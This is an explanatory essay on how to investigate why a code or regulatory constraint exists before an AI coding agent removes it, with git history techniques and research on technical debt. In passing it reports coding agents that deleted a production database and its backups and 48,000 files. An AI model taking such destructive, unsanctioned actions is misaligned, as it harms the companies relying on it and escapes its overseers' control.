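# Investigating and documenting a constraint before an automated system removes it

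## Why the purpose of a constraint matters before it is removed

A constraint is any code, test, setting, permission or rule that blocks or limits an action. For example, a line of code may reject negative payments, a permission may let only two people delete a database, or a by-law may ban parking near a hydrant. People often forget why a constraint exists while it is still in force. Someone who then finds it in the way has to keep it or remove it without knowing what purpose it serves. Programmers and lawmakers have ways of handling this, from searching old records for the reason to switching the constraint off for a day to see what happens. AI systems that edit code and change settings on their own now face the same decision, and it is an open question which of these practices they should have to follow.

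Suppose an online retailer asks an AI agent to speed up its payment service, which passes each card payment to an outside processor. The agent measures the delays and finds that payments queue at busy hours because one line in a settings file limits the service to 40 requests a second. The file has no comment explaining the limit. Deleting the line would take a moment and eliminate the queue.

The queue does make customers wait. Suppose 60 payments arrive every second during a sale. The service sends on 40 of them and the queue grows by 20 a second, so after a minute 1,200 customers are waiting, and the last in line has another 30 seconds to go. Some customers give up, and others press the button again.

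Whether the agent should delete the line depends on whether the constraint is live, meaning that it still serves a purpose, or dead, meaning that it no longer does. The settings file doesn't show which. The constraint is live if, for example, the processor suspends any shop that sends more than 50 requests a second, and an engineer chose 40 to leave a margin after a suspension stopped all sales for an afternoon. But perhaps the limit protected an old database that the company replaced three years ago, in which case the constraint is dead.

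So the agent can either remove a constraint that is still needed, which is a wrongful removal, or keep one that is no longer needed, which is a wrongful retention. If the agent deletes a limit that is still needed when traffic is at 30 payments a second, nothing happens at first. The trouble comes weeks later, when a sale first pushes traffic past 50, and by then nobody may connect the suspended account with a one-line edit. People will at least investigate the suspension, whereas wrongful retention produces no incident to investigate. It leaves a queue, some lost purchases, perhaps an engineer's clumsy workaround, and one more line in a growing body of code. A company that learns only from incidents will therefore notice wrongful removals but miss almost all wrongful retentions.

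Tests do not always settle whether the limit can safely be removed. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. Every test may pass after the agent deletes the limit, because tests of payment code usually run against a stand-in for the processor to avoid charging real cards, and the stand-in never suspends anyone. Passing tests show only that the behaviour somebody thought to test still works. If one of the tests checks that the service stays under 40 requests a second, it will fail when the agent deletes the limit. That failure is useful evidence that somebody once wanted the limit, but it does not show why they wanted it or whether that reason still applies.

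Knowing the purpose of the limit of 40 also opens up choices other than keeping or deleting it, which nobody would think of without knowing why the number was chosen. If the agent learns that the processor's ceiling is 50, it can propose a limit of 48. At 60 arrivals a second, the queue then grows by 12 a second instead of 20, and after a minute the last customer in line has to wait 15 seconds instead of 30. This leaves a smaller margin below the ceiling, which the company may or may not accept. Somebody could also ask the processor for a higher ceiling.

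### Chesterton's fence

The best-known statement of the principle comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, in *The Thing* (1929), a book of essays in defence of Catholicism. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57-The Thing* quotes the core of the passage, in which two reformers find a fence or gate across a road. The one Chesterton calls the more modern type sees no use in it and proposes to clear it away. The more intelligent type refuses and tells him to go away and think. Once he can come back and explain its use, the second reformer says, "I may allow you to destroy it." Chesterton was writing about the family household, which he thought people were abandoning without asking what it was for. Programmers have since adopted the fence as a parable about old code.

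Chesterton's passage allows a person to remove a constraint once they can state why somebody put it there, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for leaving things alone. That person might conclude that the purpose was bad from the start, that it has since become bad, or that the fence no longer serves it. Chesterton accepts any of these as a reason to pull the fence down. He even holds that Joan of Arc was the person best justified in not wearing a skirt, because she knew why women wore them. In the payment case, an agent that traces the limit to the discarded database has done all that Chesterton asks and can delete the line.

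Chesterton's fence differs from the appeal to tradition, the fallacy of calling a practice right because people have always done it. The fallacy depends on assuming that the practice was sound when it began and that its justification still holds. Chesterton assumes only that somebody had a reason for putting up the fence, and that reason may have been a bad one.

Chesterton assumes that a fence has a purpose because fences do not grow by themselves and sleepwalkers do not build them. If something that people made on purpose looks entirely pointless, the most likely explanation is that the observer has missed something. This argument is persuasive for fences, which take work to put up, but less so for software. An engineer may have copied a value such as 40 from an example in a manual, or a coding tool may have filled it in as a default, so that nobody ever had a reason for choosing it. Chesterton's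 instruction to find out first still holds, because someone who discovers that a line came from a copied template has learnt how it arose, which is what Chesterton wanted.

The rule is more awkward to apply when nobody can find the reason for a constraint. The engineer may have left, the records may be blank, and a good-faith search may turn up nothing. Read literally, the rule then forbids removal forever, and the constraints with the worst documentation become the hardest to remove, which can't be right. Chesterton does not say how long the reformer has to keep thinking, or what happens if he comes back without an answer. But the parable includes a second man who can give or withhold permission, and a practical version of the rule has to give him a larger role than Chesterton did. It also has to make use of temporary removal, which the passage doesn't discuss, by opening the gate for a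 while and watching what comes through.

### What the practices are meant to secure

A workable version of the rule aims to ensure that a later reader can find out what the constraint was for, that someone can undo its removal, and that a person or body is accountable for the decision.

Recovering a constraint's purpose depends on its rationale, the recorded reasons for the decision, which cover the need, the goal and the rejected alternatives. Engineers record these reasons in code comments and in short decision records written when they make a choice, and they search the code's history for them. Legislators put purpose clauses in statutes to state what a rule is meant to achieve.

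In software, the first place to look is usually the repository, which stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Each recorded change is called a commit. According to GitHub's glossary, a commit keeps a record of what changed, when and by whom, and usually includes a short message from the author. Developers often prepare a change on a branch, a parallel version of the files that leaves the main one untouched. They then open a pull request, which UVic Libraries describe as a request to merge the branch into the main version. Colleagues can comment on a pull request before anyone accepts it, so if two engineers argued about whether the limit should be 40 or 60, the argument is probably recorded there. The agent in the payment case can therefore start with the commit that introduced the line. Its message may explain the limit, for example "limit to 40/s after processor suspended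 us", or it may be as uninformative as "fix".

Restoring a deleted constraint does not undo what happened while it was missing from production, the system that real customers use. A repository keeps the old version of every file, so anyone with access can put the deleted line back in a minute, but if the processor has suspended the shop, putting the limit back will not lift the suspension. Data loss can be even worse. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that when a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, the backups were lost too, because they sat on the same storage volume. Staged removal limits such harm, because an engineer who disables a constraint for an hour, or for a small share of cases, can restore it before the harm has spread.

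Ideally, every constraint has an owner, a person or body with authority over it and responsibility for the results of removing it. Escalation means that whoever wants the constraint removed stops and refers the decision to the owner, so that someone answers for it. In the payment case, the owner might be the manager who handles the contract with the processor, and she may be able to explain the 40 in one sentence. Even if she can't, she has the authority, which the agent lacks, to weigh a slow checkout against the risk of a suspension, and it is her job to deal with a suspension if one follows. A sunset provision, under which a rule expires on a set date unless somebody renews it, makes a known body restate the case for the rule at intervals. This helps both to recover the rule's purpose and to establish who answers for the decision to keep or remove it.

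Being able to reverse a removal can partly make up for not knowing the constraint's purpose. If nobody can explain why a limit exists, a cautious trial without it may reveal the reason, and the trial is defensible because an engineer is watching and can stop it. When a removal is permanent, as with deleted records, knowing the purpose and having the owner's consent matter much more.

### When an agent does the removing

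Here, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands, with little or no supervision of each step. A coding agent is one that works on software. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are widely used examples.

An agent that meets an unexplained limit is worse placed than a human engineer in some ways that matter here. It works fast, so a mistake can be complete before anybody looks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported on a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An agent also usually carries no memory from one session to the next. Anthropic states in its documentation that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, the text that the model has available to work from, and that only written instructions and saved notes carry over. An agent that learnt on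 Monday why the limit is 40 may well not know on Thursday. It also cannot ask a colleague in passing, which is how people learn a great deal of undocumented knowledge. Unless someone has given the agent a channel for questions and it stops to use it, it has only what somebody wrote down.

Notes for an agent usually go in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it works on a project. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 such files from 1,925 repositories, compares them to the README that introduces a project to human newcomers, and notes that tools such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot load them at the start of a session. The name is not settled, and *Agent READMEs* uses "agent context files" while *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) prefers "agent instruction files". The 2026 paper also reviews a quickly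 growing body of research, including a study of what these files leave out about how a project's software evolved.

A team could put the reason for the payment limit into such a file in one line, with the name of the person to ask. That would probably be the simplest protection available, but the agent could still ignore it. Anthropic's documentation describes these files as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action whatever the model decides, a developer has to install a hook, a separate check that runs before the agent uses a tool. Instruction files also go out of date, and an agent may follow an old one even when the code contradicts it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex did this in 20 of 80 runs, rewriting working code to match the file. If the processor raises its ceiling to 200 and nobody edits the file, the line will keep protecting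 the old limit after the reason for it is gone.

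## The cost of never removing constraints

If a payment processor raises its limit but an instruction file still enforces the old one, the file contains a dead constraint. One dead constraint does very little harm, but companies and governments rarely have only one. Adding a constraint is usually easier than removing it, so dead constraints accumulate over the years.

### Why constraints accumulate

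People tend to add a constraint for a specific reason. An engineer writes a check that would have prevented a recent outage, or a ministry writes an inspection rule after a bridge collapses. Whoever adds the constraint knows the reason and gets some credit for responding. When the reason later disappears, the constraint keeps working as before, so nothing prompts anyone to remove it.

The person who would have to remove a constraint also stands to lose more than they gain. Suppose a company requires each of its 200 engineers to spend two minutes a month on a release form. That adds up to 24 minutes a year for each engineer and 80 hours for the company. Finding out whether anybody still uses the form would take one engineer an eight-hour working day. Removing it would save the company that much time in about five weeks, but would take 20 years to save the engineer that much of her own. And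 if the form turns out to feed an audit she had never heard of, she will be blamed for removing it, a risk her colleagues avoid by leaving it alone.

Constraints can also overlap or conflict, which makes later changes harder. Ten constraints form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs don't matter, but someone who wants to change one constraint has to work out which do. As constraints accumulate and nobody removes them, the system gets harder to change, which is one meaning of ossification.

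These incentives matter only once somebody has thought of removing something. Gabrielle Adams and colleagues tested whether people think of it in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), a set of eight experiments published in *Nature*. In one experiment, participants had to alter a Lego structure so that its roof would hold a brick above a toy figure without collapsing. The roof rested on a small block that made it unstable. Participants could add more supports, or they could remove the block and let the roof sit on the wide pillar below. According to an interview with one of the researchers in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, success paid a dollar, minus 10 cents for each added piece, so participants who simply removed the block earned the full dollar.

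Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that only 40 of 98 participants (41%) removed the block when the instructions mentioned just the price of adding pieces. When the instructions also said that removing pieces was free, 60 of 99 (61%) did so. The first group could have worked out that removal was free, so the extra words mainly brought removal to mind. In other experiments, people missed the subtractive answer more often when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, or when they were under a heavier mental load. Adams and colleagues also found that about 11% of the suggestions sent to a new university president proposed getting rid of an existing rule, practice or programme.

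The effect varies with the task and the people. Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated the Lego experiment and a task of making a grid symmetrical, and only partly confirmed the original results. Children of nine and ten overlooked subtraction more than adults did. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compares people with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, lists several possible causes from earlier research, including that people may think of additive ideas more readily, associate "more" with "better", and consider subtractive changes less creative.

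Subtraction neglect probably matters most for constraints that barely bother anyone. In the payment case, the limit blocked the agent's task, so deleting it was the obvious idea. When a redundant check only adds a minute to every release, people are less likely to think of removing it. The Lego result also doesn't account for the fear of breaking something, because participants could see the whole structure and knew what the block did. An engineer looking at an old permission has to think of removing it and then face a risk she can't see.

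### What accumulated rules cost an economy

Governments usually assess the costs and benefits of new regulations one at a time. Each rule can pass that assessment while the rules together still slow the economy, because firms have to comply with all of them at once. Measuring the combined effect requires a way to count rules.

Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin developed the RegData database at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Its software searches the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled rules of US federal agencies, for five expressions that usually signal an obligation or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". It then uses the wording of each part of the code to estimate the probability that the part applies to a given industry. If a part contains 200 of these expressions and has a 0.9 probability of applying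 to trucking, it adds 180 to trucking's total. The software adds up these results across all parts to get a figure for each industry in each year.

Bentley Coffey, McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used these figures to study 22 US industries from 1977 to 2012 in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, a 2016 working paper published in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in 2020. In their model, growth comes from firms investing in better products and cheaper production, and from new firms entering the market. A rule that diverts money from such investment reduces current output and the improvements that firms would have built on later. The economists derived a regression equation from this model, fitted it to the data, and then ran the fitted model with regulation held at its 1980 level.

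"The Cumulative Cost of Regulations" estimates that the growth of federal regulation after 1980 slowed US economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. It estimates that without that added regulation, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger in 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion, or $13,000 per person. The total is sensitive to modest errors in the annual effect because the effect accumulates over 32 years. An extra 0.7% a year makes an economy 25% larger over that period, while an extra 0.2% makes it less than 7% larger.

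The counts are an obvious weak point. An order to keep a logbook and an order to build a second containment wall around a reactor each count as one "must", although the second may cost a million times as much. A sentence that relaxes a rule, such as "small firms shall be exempt", can even raise the count. McLaughlin and Al-Ubaydli answer that RegData improves on the older practice of counting pages, since it picks out binding language and assigns it to industries. That is true, and random errors would tend to hide an effect of regulation. But a word count still doesn't measure burden, and the errors may not be random.

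A larger difficulty is that the $4 trillion is an estimate of lost output rather than of the loss to society. Coffey and colleagues estimate regulation's net effect on output, so their figure already includes the gain if a rule increases trade by preventing fraud. But gross domestic product leaves out most of the value of a longer life or cleaner air. For example, the US government removed most of the lead from petrol in the mid-1980s, and holding regulation at its 1980 level would have kept that lead in the air.

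The comparison economy also exists only in the model. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) relays a warning from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, that such top-down estimates face "conceptual and methodological hurdles". One hurdle is that governments often regulate an industry because it is already in trouble, so slow growth can be a cause of regulation as well as a result. Coffey and colleagues deal with this by deriving their equation from a stated model, so that readers can see what each estimate means. This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the result only as good as the model. In 2018, Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used RegData to test whether regulation explained the decline in new American businesses, and found little or no effect. That finding fits poorly with an account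 in which the entry of new firms is one source of growth.

Even if the estimate were exactly right, it would cover every rule added after 1980, and a count of the word "must" can't distinguish rules that still serve a purpose from those that don't.

### Slow procedure as a different problem

American administrative lawyers use "ossification" in another sense. The classic account is Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its final decision. From the 1970s, courts examined those explanations more closely, and presidents required agencies to submit economic analyses of major rules to the White House. McGarity argued that agencies responded by making fewer rules, moving policy into informal guidance and leaving old rules alone, since revising one meant repeating the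 whole process.

Accumulation concerns how many rules are in force, while McGarity's thesis concerns how hard it is to make or change one. An agency that issues rules quickly and never reviews them will accumulate many. Heavy procedure may lead another agency to issue few rules and repeal none. The remedies can conflict, because requiring more analysis before each new rule may slow accumulation but also make existing rules harder to remove.

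Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested McGarity's thesis in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), using rules that the US Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over them as procedural requirements grew. The Yackees found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread slowdown. The department kept issuing many rules and finished most of them reasonably fast. In a 2010 study of federal agencies more broadly, they found that some procedures were associated with faster completion.

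These results are evidence against the strong form of the thesis, that procedure has nearly halted rule-making. They are less informative about removing rules, because a dataset of finished rules leaves out those that officials never started when the process looked too daunting. Repeals are especially likely to be missing, since few people campaign hard against a rule that takes each firm a few hours a year.

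### Code that nobody removes

In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and László Bélády studied successive releases of OS/360, an IBM operating system, and Lehman went on to formulate the law of increasing complexity. Under this law, a program's structure becomes more complex as people keep changing it, unless somebody works to maintain or reduce that complexity. In the payment service, for example, an engineer adds a limit for one processor, then an exception for wholesale customers, then an exception to that exception for refunds. Each change is small and sensible, but ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody has tested most of them.

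Lehman's law describes a tendency for a program's complexity to grow as it changes, unless someone works to contain it. The "unless" makes the law hard to refute, since anyone can say that a program stayed simple because somebody did the work. In practice, the law means that keeping a system simple takes continuing effort, so a team that spends all its time on new features has in effect decided to let complexity grow.

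Some of the surplus is dead code, meaning code that no longer runs or whose result nothing uses. Dead code can still cost money, because engineers read it when trying to understand the program and update it when they change something nearby. It is also hard to recognise. A routine that runs only at the end of the financial year looks dead for most of the year, and a check for a rare kind of fraud may not run for several years.

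Researchers usually measure the wider effect as part of technical debt, which covers choices that save time now but make later changes more expensive. Terese Besker, Antonio Martini and Jan Bosch have produced some of the best-known peer-reviewed figures. For a 2017 paper they surveyed 258 people and interviewed 32 software practitioners, who estimated on average that technical debt wasted 36% of development time. In a later study, 43 developers reported their lost time twice a week for seven weeks, and the average was 23%, or about nine hours of a 40-hour week. Much of that time went into extra testing, and developers often said that existing debt had forced them to add more debt.

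The 23% deserves more trust because the developers reported it within days instead of guessing about their work in general. But it is still their estimate of what they would have saved in a cleaner system, which nobody can observe. Technical debt also covers much more than dead constraints. It includes tangled designs and missing tests, and a missing test is a constraint that somebody should have added.

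### Whether AI-written code adds to the pile

If a tool can write code in seconds, the effort of writing it no longer limits how much code a project contains. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits with explicit traces of one of five AI coding assistants, in 6,299 public repositories. They checked the code before and after each commit with programs that search for known problems, and attributed a problem to the AI commit only if it was new and appeared on a line the commit had changed.

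They found 484,366 problems introduced by the AI commits, although about 91% of the commits introduced none. Code smells, which make code harder to understand and maintain without necessarily breaking it, accounted for 89.3%. At least 70,000 of the problems, or about 14%, were variables, arguments or imports that the code never used, so some of the code was dead from the day it was committed. The commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

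Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the latest version of its repository, and 22.7% of those they could track were still there. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). Developers may fix most problems soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest. But the age groups come from different periods and tools, so the comparison doesn't follow one set of problems over time. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported problems were real. The study also counted a file's problems as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file.

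The study has no human comparison group, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. It therefore can't show that people would have left less behind. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five coding agents with a matched human baseline, using 37,623 pull requests. The odds that agent code contained a security smell, a pattern associated with vulnerabilities, were 37% lower than for human code. Most of the difference came from fewer passwords written directly into the code and fewer commands that run text as code. Agents can therefore introduce more security problems than they fix and still do better than people on this measure.

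Agents look worst relative to humans on duplication. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for new functions that do the same job as existing ones but are written differently, which ordinary tools for finding copies tend to miss. They converted each function into a vector, a list of numbers representing what it does, and scored each pull request by the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any function already in the project. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans. The agents' average is 1.87 times as high, but this doesn't mean they wrote 87% more duplicates, because the score measures similarity, not the number of duplicates. The comparison covers 617 pull requests from a single project, crewAI, and other projects may differ.

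When a constraint is duplicated, a developer who changes one copy may miss the other. For example, if an agent writes a second function that checks payment limits and a developer raises the limit only in the first, the old limit still applies wherever the program calls the second. Reviewers may not catch this. In a wider set of Python projects, Huang and colleagues found that reviewers expressed less anger and disgust about agents' pull requests than about humans'.

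Agents also seem to delete less code than humans do. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), human pull requests touched more files and removed more code than agent pull requests, with medium-sized differences. This resembles the Lego result, but agents may simply receive narrower tasks, and a person who asks for one small fix doesn't want unrelated code removed. Huang and colleagues found almost equal additions, averaging 23.78 lines for agents and 23.01 for humans. Removals averaged 16.60 lines for agents and 25.51 for humans, but they did not mark that difference as statistically significant.

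Once added to a project, agent code lasts at least as long as human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source repositories and found a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). At any given moment, an unchanged agent-written line was about 17% less likely to be changed than an unchanged human-written line in the same repository. This contradicts the claim that agent code is disposable. It is less clear whether the finding is good news, since a line can last because it works well or because people are afraid to change it.

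Such comparisons also depend heavily on which code researchers count. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), about 34% of the human lines were in vendored folders, which hold outside code copied into a project's own repository, compared with under 4% of the agent lines. Including these folders raised the share of human lines that somebody had modified from 30.1% to 50.3%. The time period also matters. Within 14 days of acceptance, developers had modified 12.0% of the lines from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, and 9.6% of human lines, but over the whole period Devin's code did not differ from human code.

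Developers may understand their code less well even when the code is fine. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh about ten kinds of technical debt. The most common concern, shared by 73.0%, was harm to collaboration, learning and skills, and participants also worried about understanding their code less well. These are opinions from volunteers in one country. But a developer who never understood why a check was there will find it harder to tell whether anyone still needs it a year later.

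The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that agents add some dead and duplicated code, and that a good part of it stays. It is still unclear whether they leave a project worse off than human developers would have. In *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 academic and practitioner sources on this kind of debt and found no standard benchmark for measuring it.

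### How many retained constraints are dead

None of these figures measures wrongful retention. The estimates for regulation and technical debt combine dead constraints with live ones and with problems that aren't constraints at all. They also miss some losses. Besker's developers reported their own lost hours, so that estimate would not count the customers who gave up in a payment queue. To measure wrongful retention, a researcher has to sort individual constraints into live and dead ones.

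César Soto-Valero and colleagues came close to doing this for software dependencies in *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (2021). A dependency is an outside library that a project lists as necessary, and each one may restrict which versions of other libraries the project can use. The researchers analysed 723,444 dependency relationships among 9,639 Java packages and found that 75.1% were unused. But only 2.7% of all the relationships were unused dependencies that a project's developers had declared themselves. Another 15.4% were unused and inherited from parent projects, and 57% were unused dependencies of other dependencies, which the developers may never have seen.

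Much of what a system carries can therefore be unused, even when the people running it declared very little of it. Dependencies are unusually easy to check because software can detect whether a program uses a library, though it makes mistakes when the program loads code by name as it runs. No such check exists for most rate limits, permissions or laws, so a researcher would have to investigate them one by one.

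## Searching version history for the reason a piece of code exists

Investigating a constraint in code usually starts in the repository. Version-control archaeology means searching past commits and linked discussions to learn why a piece of code exists. Most software teams record their commits with Git, which has several commands for searching them. In the payment case, suppose line 12 of `payments.conf` reads `max_requests_per_second = 40`, and the agent wants to know why.

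### Finding the commit behind a line

The usual first command is `git blame -L 12,12 payments.conf`. It returns the line with the identifier, author and date of the last commit that changed it. `git show` with that identifier returns the commit's message and its diff, which lists the lines the commit added and removed. If the message explains the limit, the search may take only a minute.

Often the last commit only changed the spacing or moved the line, and the reason is in an earlier commit. The `-w` option ignores changes in spacing, `-M` follows lines moved within a file, and `-C` follows lines that came from other files. By default, Git detects a move within a file only if the text has at least 20 letters and digits, or 40 for a move between files. The limit line has 22, so `-M` would follow it but `-C` would miss it unless the agent lowered the threshold with `-C10`.

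Reformatting a whole project causes more trouble, because a single commit becomes the last to change nearly every line. Teams can list such commits in a file, by convention `.git-blame-ignore-revs`, and pass it to `git blame` with `--ignore-revs-file`. Git then attributes each line to the previous commit that changed it or its neighbours. This attribution is partly a guess and can be wrong where the reformatting split one line into three.

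`git blame` covers only lines that still exist, but `git log -S'max_requests_per_second'` can also find deleted code. It returns the commits that changed how many times the text occurs in a file, and the oldest is normally the one that introduced it. If an engineer later lowered the limit from 60 to 40, `-S` would skip that commit because the number of occurrences stayed the same. `git log -G'max_requests_per_second'` would include it, because `-G` returns every commit that added or removed a line matching the pattern. `git log -L 12,12:payments.conf` lists the commits that changed the setting's line, newest first, with their diffs. The agent may need both the commit that introduced the limit and the one that lowered it, since the company's reasons for the two changes may differ.

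### From the commit to the discussion

Many commit messages end with a number such as #2715, which on GitHub refers to an issue or a pull request. An issue is a bug report or request with a discussion underneath, and a pull request often includes reviewers' comments on particular lines of code. Sometimes only the issue mentions the commit, so it also helps to search the issues for the commit's identifier. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) automated both searches for 63 commits and also followed references between issues and pull requests. When they read the results, they found that 41 of the 114 issues and pull requests were mainly about some other change, so somebody still has to check whether a linked discussion is relevant.

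An engineer can sometimes use `git bisect` to test a suspected reason. Given an older and a newer commit that behave differently, the command finds the commit that caused the change by repeatedly testing the one in the middle of the remaining range. Each test halves the range, so 800 commits need about ten tests. Suppose an old issue suggests that the limit of 40 protected the company's database. The engineer writes a script that removes the limit, sends a burst of requests to a test copy of the service, and checks whether the database fails. The database fails with a version from four years ago but not with today's. If `git bisect` then traces the change to the commit that replaced the database, she has good evidence that this reason no longer applies.

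She still hasn't shown that it was the only reason. The script also can't test for a suspension by the payment processor, because the processor's rules aren't in the repository.

### The OkHttp commit that dropped ALPN

OkHttp is an open-source library that Java and Android programs use to send web requests. Its developers once removed the code in `Platform.java` that supported ALPN, which extends the encryption protocol TLS so that a program can tell a server which application protocols it can use. The missing support constrains anyone who needs ALPN, and a developer who wants to restore it should first find out why it was removed.

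The deleted lines no longer appear in `git blame`, but searching for them with `git log -S` finds the commit that removed them. Its message, "Dropping ALPN support", gives the goal of the change but not why it was needed.

Sun and colleagues traced the rest to a comment in the code and two issues. The comment, which describes the class in `Platform.java`, mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4, and issues 647 and 666 contain the details. The call that set the ALPN protocols was not thread-safe, so it could go wrong when two parts of a program used it at once, and it crashed programs inside Android's encryption library. Issue 666 also records alternatives the developers considered, including small code changes to work around the bug until a permanent fix in Android was widely available.

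A developer who read only the commit message might restore ALPN, see it work on a recent phone, and bring back the crashes for people with older ones. After reading the issues, she can check whether every Android version the library now supports has the fix. If so, the constraint is no longer needed and she can remove it with some confidence.

### How often the reason is on record

In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), Yingchen Tian and colleagues studied commit messages from five open-source Java projects. They concluded that a good message summarises what changed and why, and found that, on average, about 44% of messages could be improved.

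Sun and colleagues studied 63 commits from Tian's collection. Two annotators read every sentence in the commit messages, relevant issues, pull requests, code reviews and nearby code comments, and labelled those that gave part of the rationale. They separated the goal of a change, such as "add a version that accepts a status code", from the need behind it, such as "tests cannot check any status except 200". The table gives the number of commits, out of 63, for which they found each kind of information.

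| Part of the rationale | Found anywhere | In the commit message | Only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| Need | 34 | 10 | 24 |
| Rejected alternatives | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Side effects | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Limits on how to make the change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The commit messages alone explain the need for 10 of the 63 changes (16%). Including the linked discussions and comments raises this to 34 (54%). The annotators found no explanation of the need for the other 29, though it may be recorded in chats or mailing lists, which they did not search.

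The 16% is much lower than Tian's result, in which more than half of the messages were good enough, probably because the two teams used different criteria. Sun and colleagues count a statement of what the developer wanted to achieve as a goal, and only the problem behind it as a need. Their test is more useful to anyone thinking of removing a constraint, because "limit requests to 40 a second" is a clear goal, but the agent in the payment case would still not know why the limit exists.

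Sixty-three commits is a small sample, and the reasons for changes are probably harder to find in ordinary software, because all five projects are popular and hold their discussions in public, and Sun and colleagues excluded very large commits and those that mixed unrelated changes. Even so, only 253 of the 2,602 sentences in the relevant material, about one in ten, gave any part of the rationale.

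### Where the search breaks down

Sometimes the version history doesn't record a reason. One of the 63 commits, from the testing tool JUnit4, had an empty message and no linked discussion, and it only added a few TODO comments. Structured commit messages with a fixed place for the reason could prevent some of these gaps, but only for commits made after a team adopts them.

Sometimes the reason is recorded outside the repository being searched. Copying a Git repository copies its commits but not the issues on its hosting site. If a company moves to a new issue tracker and shuts down the old one, nobody can look up the ticket behind a message such as "fix for PAY-1182". When code was imported from another project, `git blame` attributes every line to the person who copied the files in, and the search has to continue in the original repository, if it still exists. Automated systems often work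 on a shallow clone, a copy that contains only the most recent commits. In a shallow clone, `git blame` attributes almost every line to the oldest available commit until somebody runs `git fetch --unshallow` to get the rest of the history.

Commits can also be too big. Many teams squash a pull request when they accept it, which combines its commits into one and may drop their separate messages from the main history. A tangled commit mixes changes made for different purposes, so its message may describe a new feature when the line in question belonged to a bug fix. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) point out in *AtomicCommitBench* that coding agents often finish a session with one squashed patch (a set of changes to the code) that mixes features, fixes, tests and settings. To see whether agents could separate such changes afterwards, the researchers took 800 runs of consecutive commits, each by a single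 developer, from ten Python projects, squashed each run into one patch, and asked agents to sort the pieces back into commits.

Sorting the changes by file doesn't work well, because in 35.4% of the runs at least one file contained changes from different commits, and 59.5% of the original commits touched two or more files. Lin and colleagues scored the agents on a scale where 1 matches the developer's grouping and 0 is about what chance would give. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working through Codex, scored 0.46, and the lowest of the four agents scored 0.29. Developers can reasonably group the same changes in different ways, so a perfect score isn't the right target, but agents can't be relied on to restore the original structure. The score also ignores commit messages, and even an agent that regroups the changes perfectly can't recover a reason that was recorded only in a discarded message.

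Badly divided commits also interfere with `git bisect`, which needs code that runs at every step. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* that this is why Linux developers require the kernel to build and run after each patch in a series. They used four existing methods to split 131 large patches written by an agent, and between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting histories contained at least one commit after which the project's tests would not load.

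### Having a model collect the reasons

Reading dozens of comments to explain one line of code is tedious, and language models seem well suited to it. Sun and colleagues built Argus, a tool that gathers the material linked to a commit and has a model label the sentences that give a goal, need or rejected alternative, then briefly summarize each. They developed the model's instructions on 13 of their commits and tested them on the other 50, using OpenAI's o4-mini.

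Argus found 93.2% of the sentences that the annotators labelled (its recall), but only 51.4% of the labels it assigned were correct (its precision). The results were best for goals, which are usually in the commit message anyway. For needs, recall was 91.1% and precision was 39.2%. For alternatives, 8 of the 52 sentences it identified were correct. Two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, made more false identifications overall than o4-mini with the same instructions. With instructions rewritten for each model, GPT-5.2 made 146, slightly fewer than o4-mini's 155, while Gemini 3 Flash still made 339.

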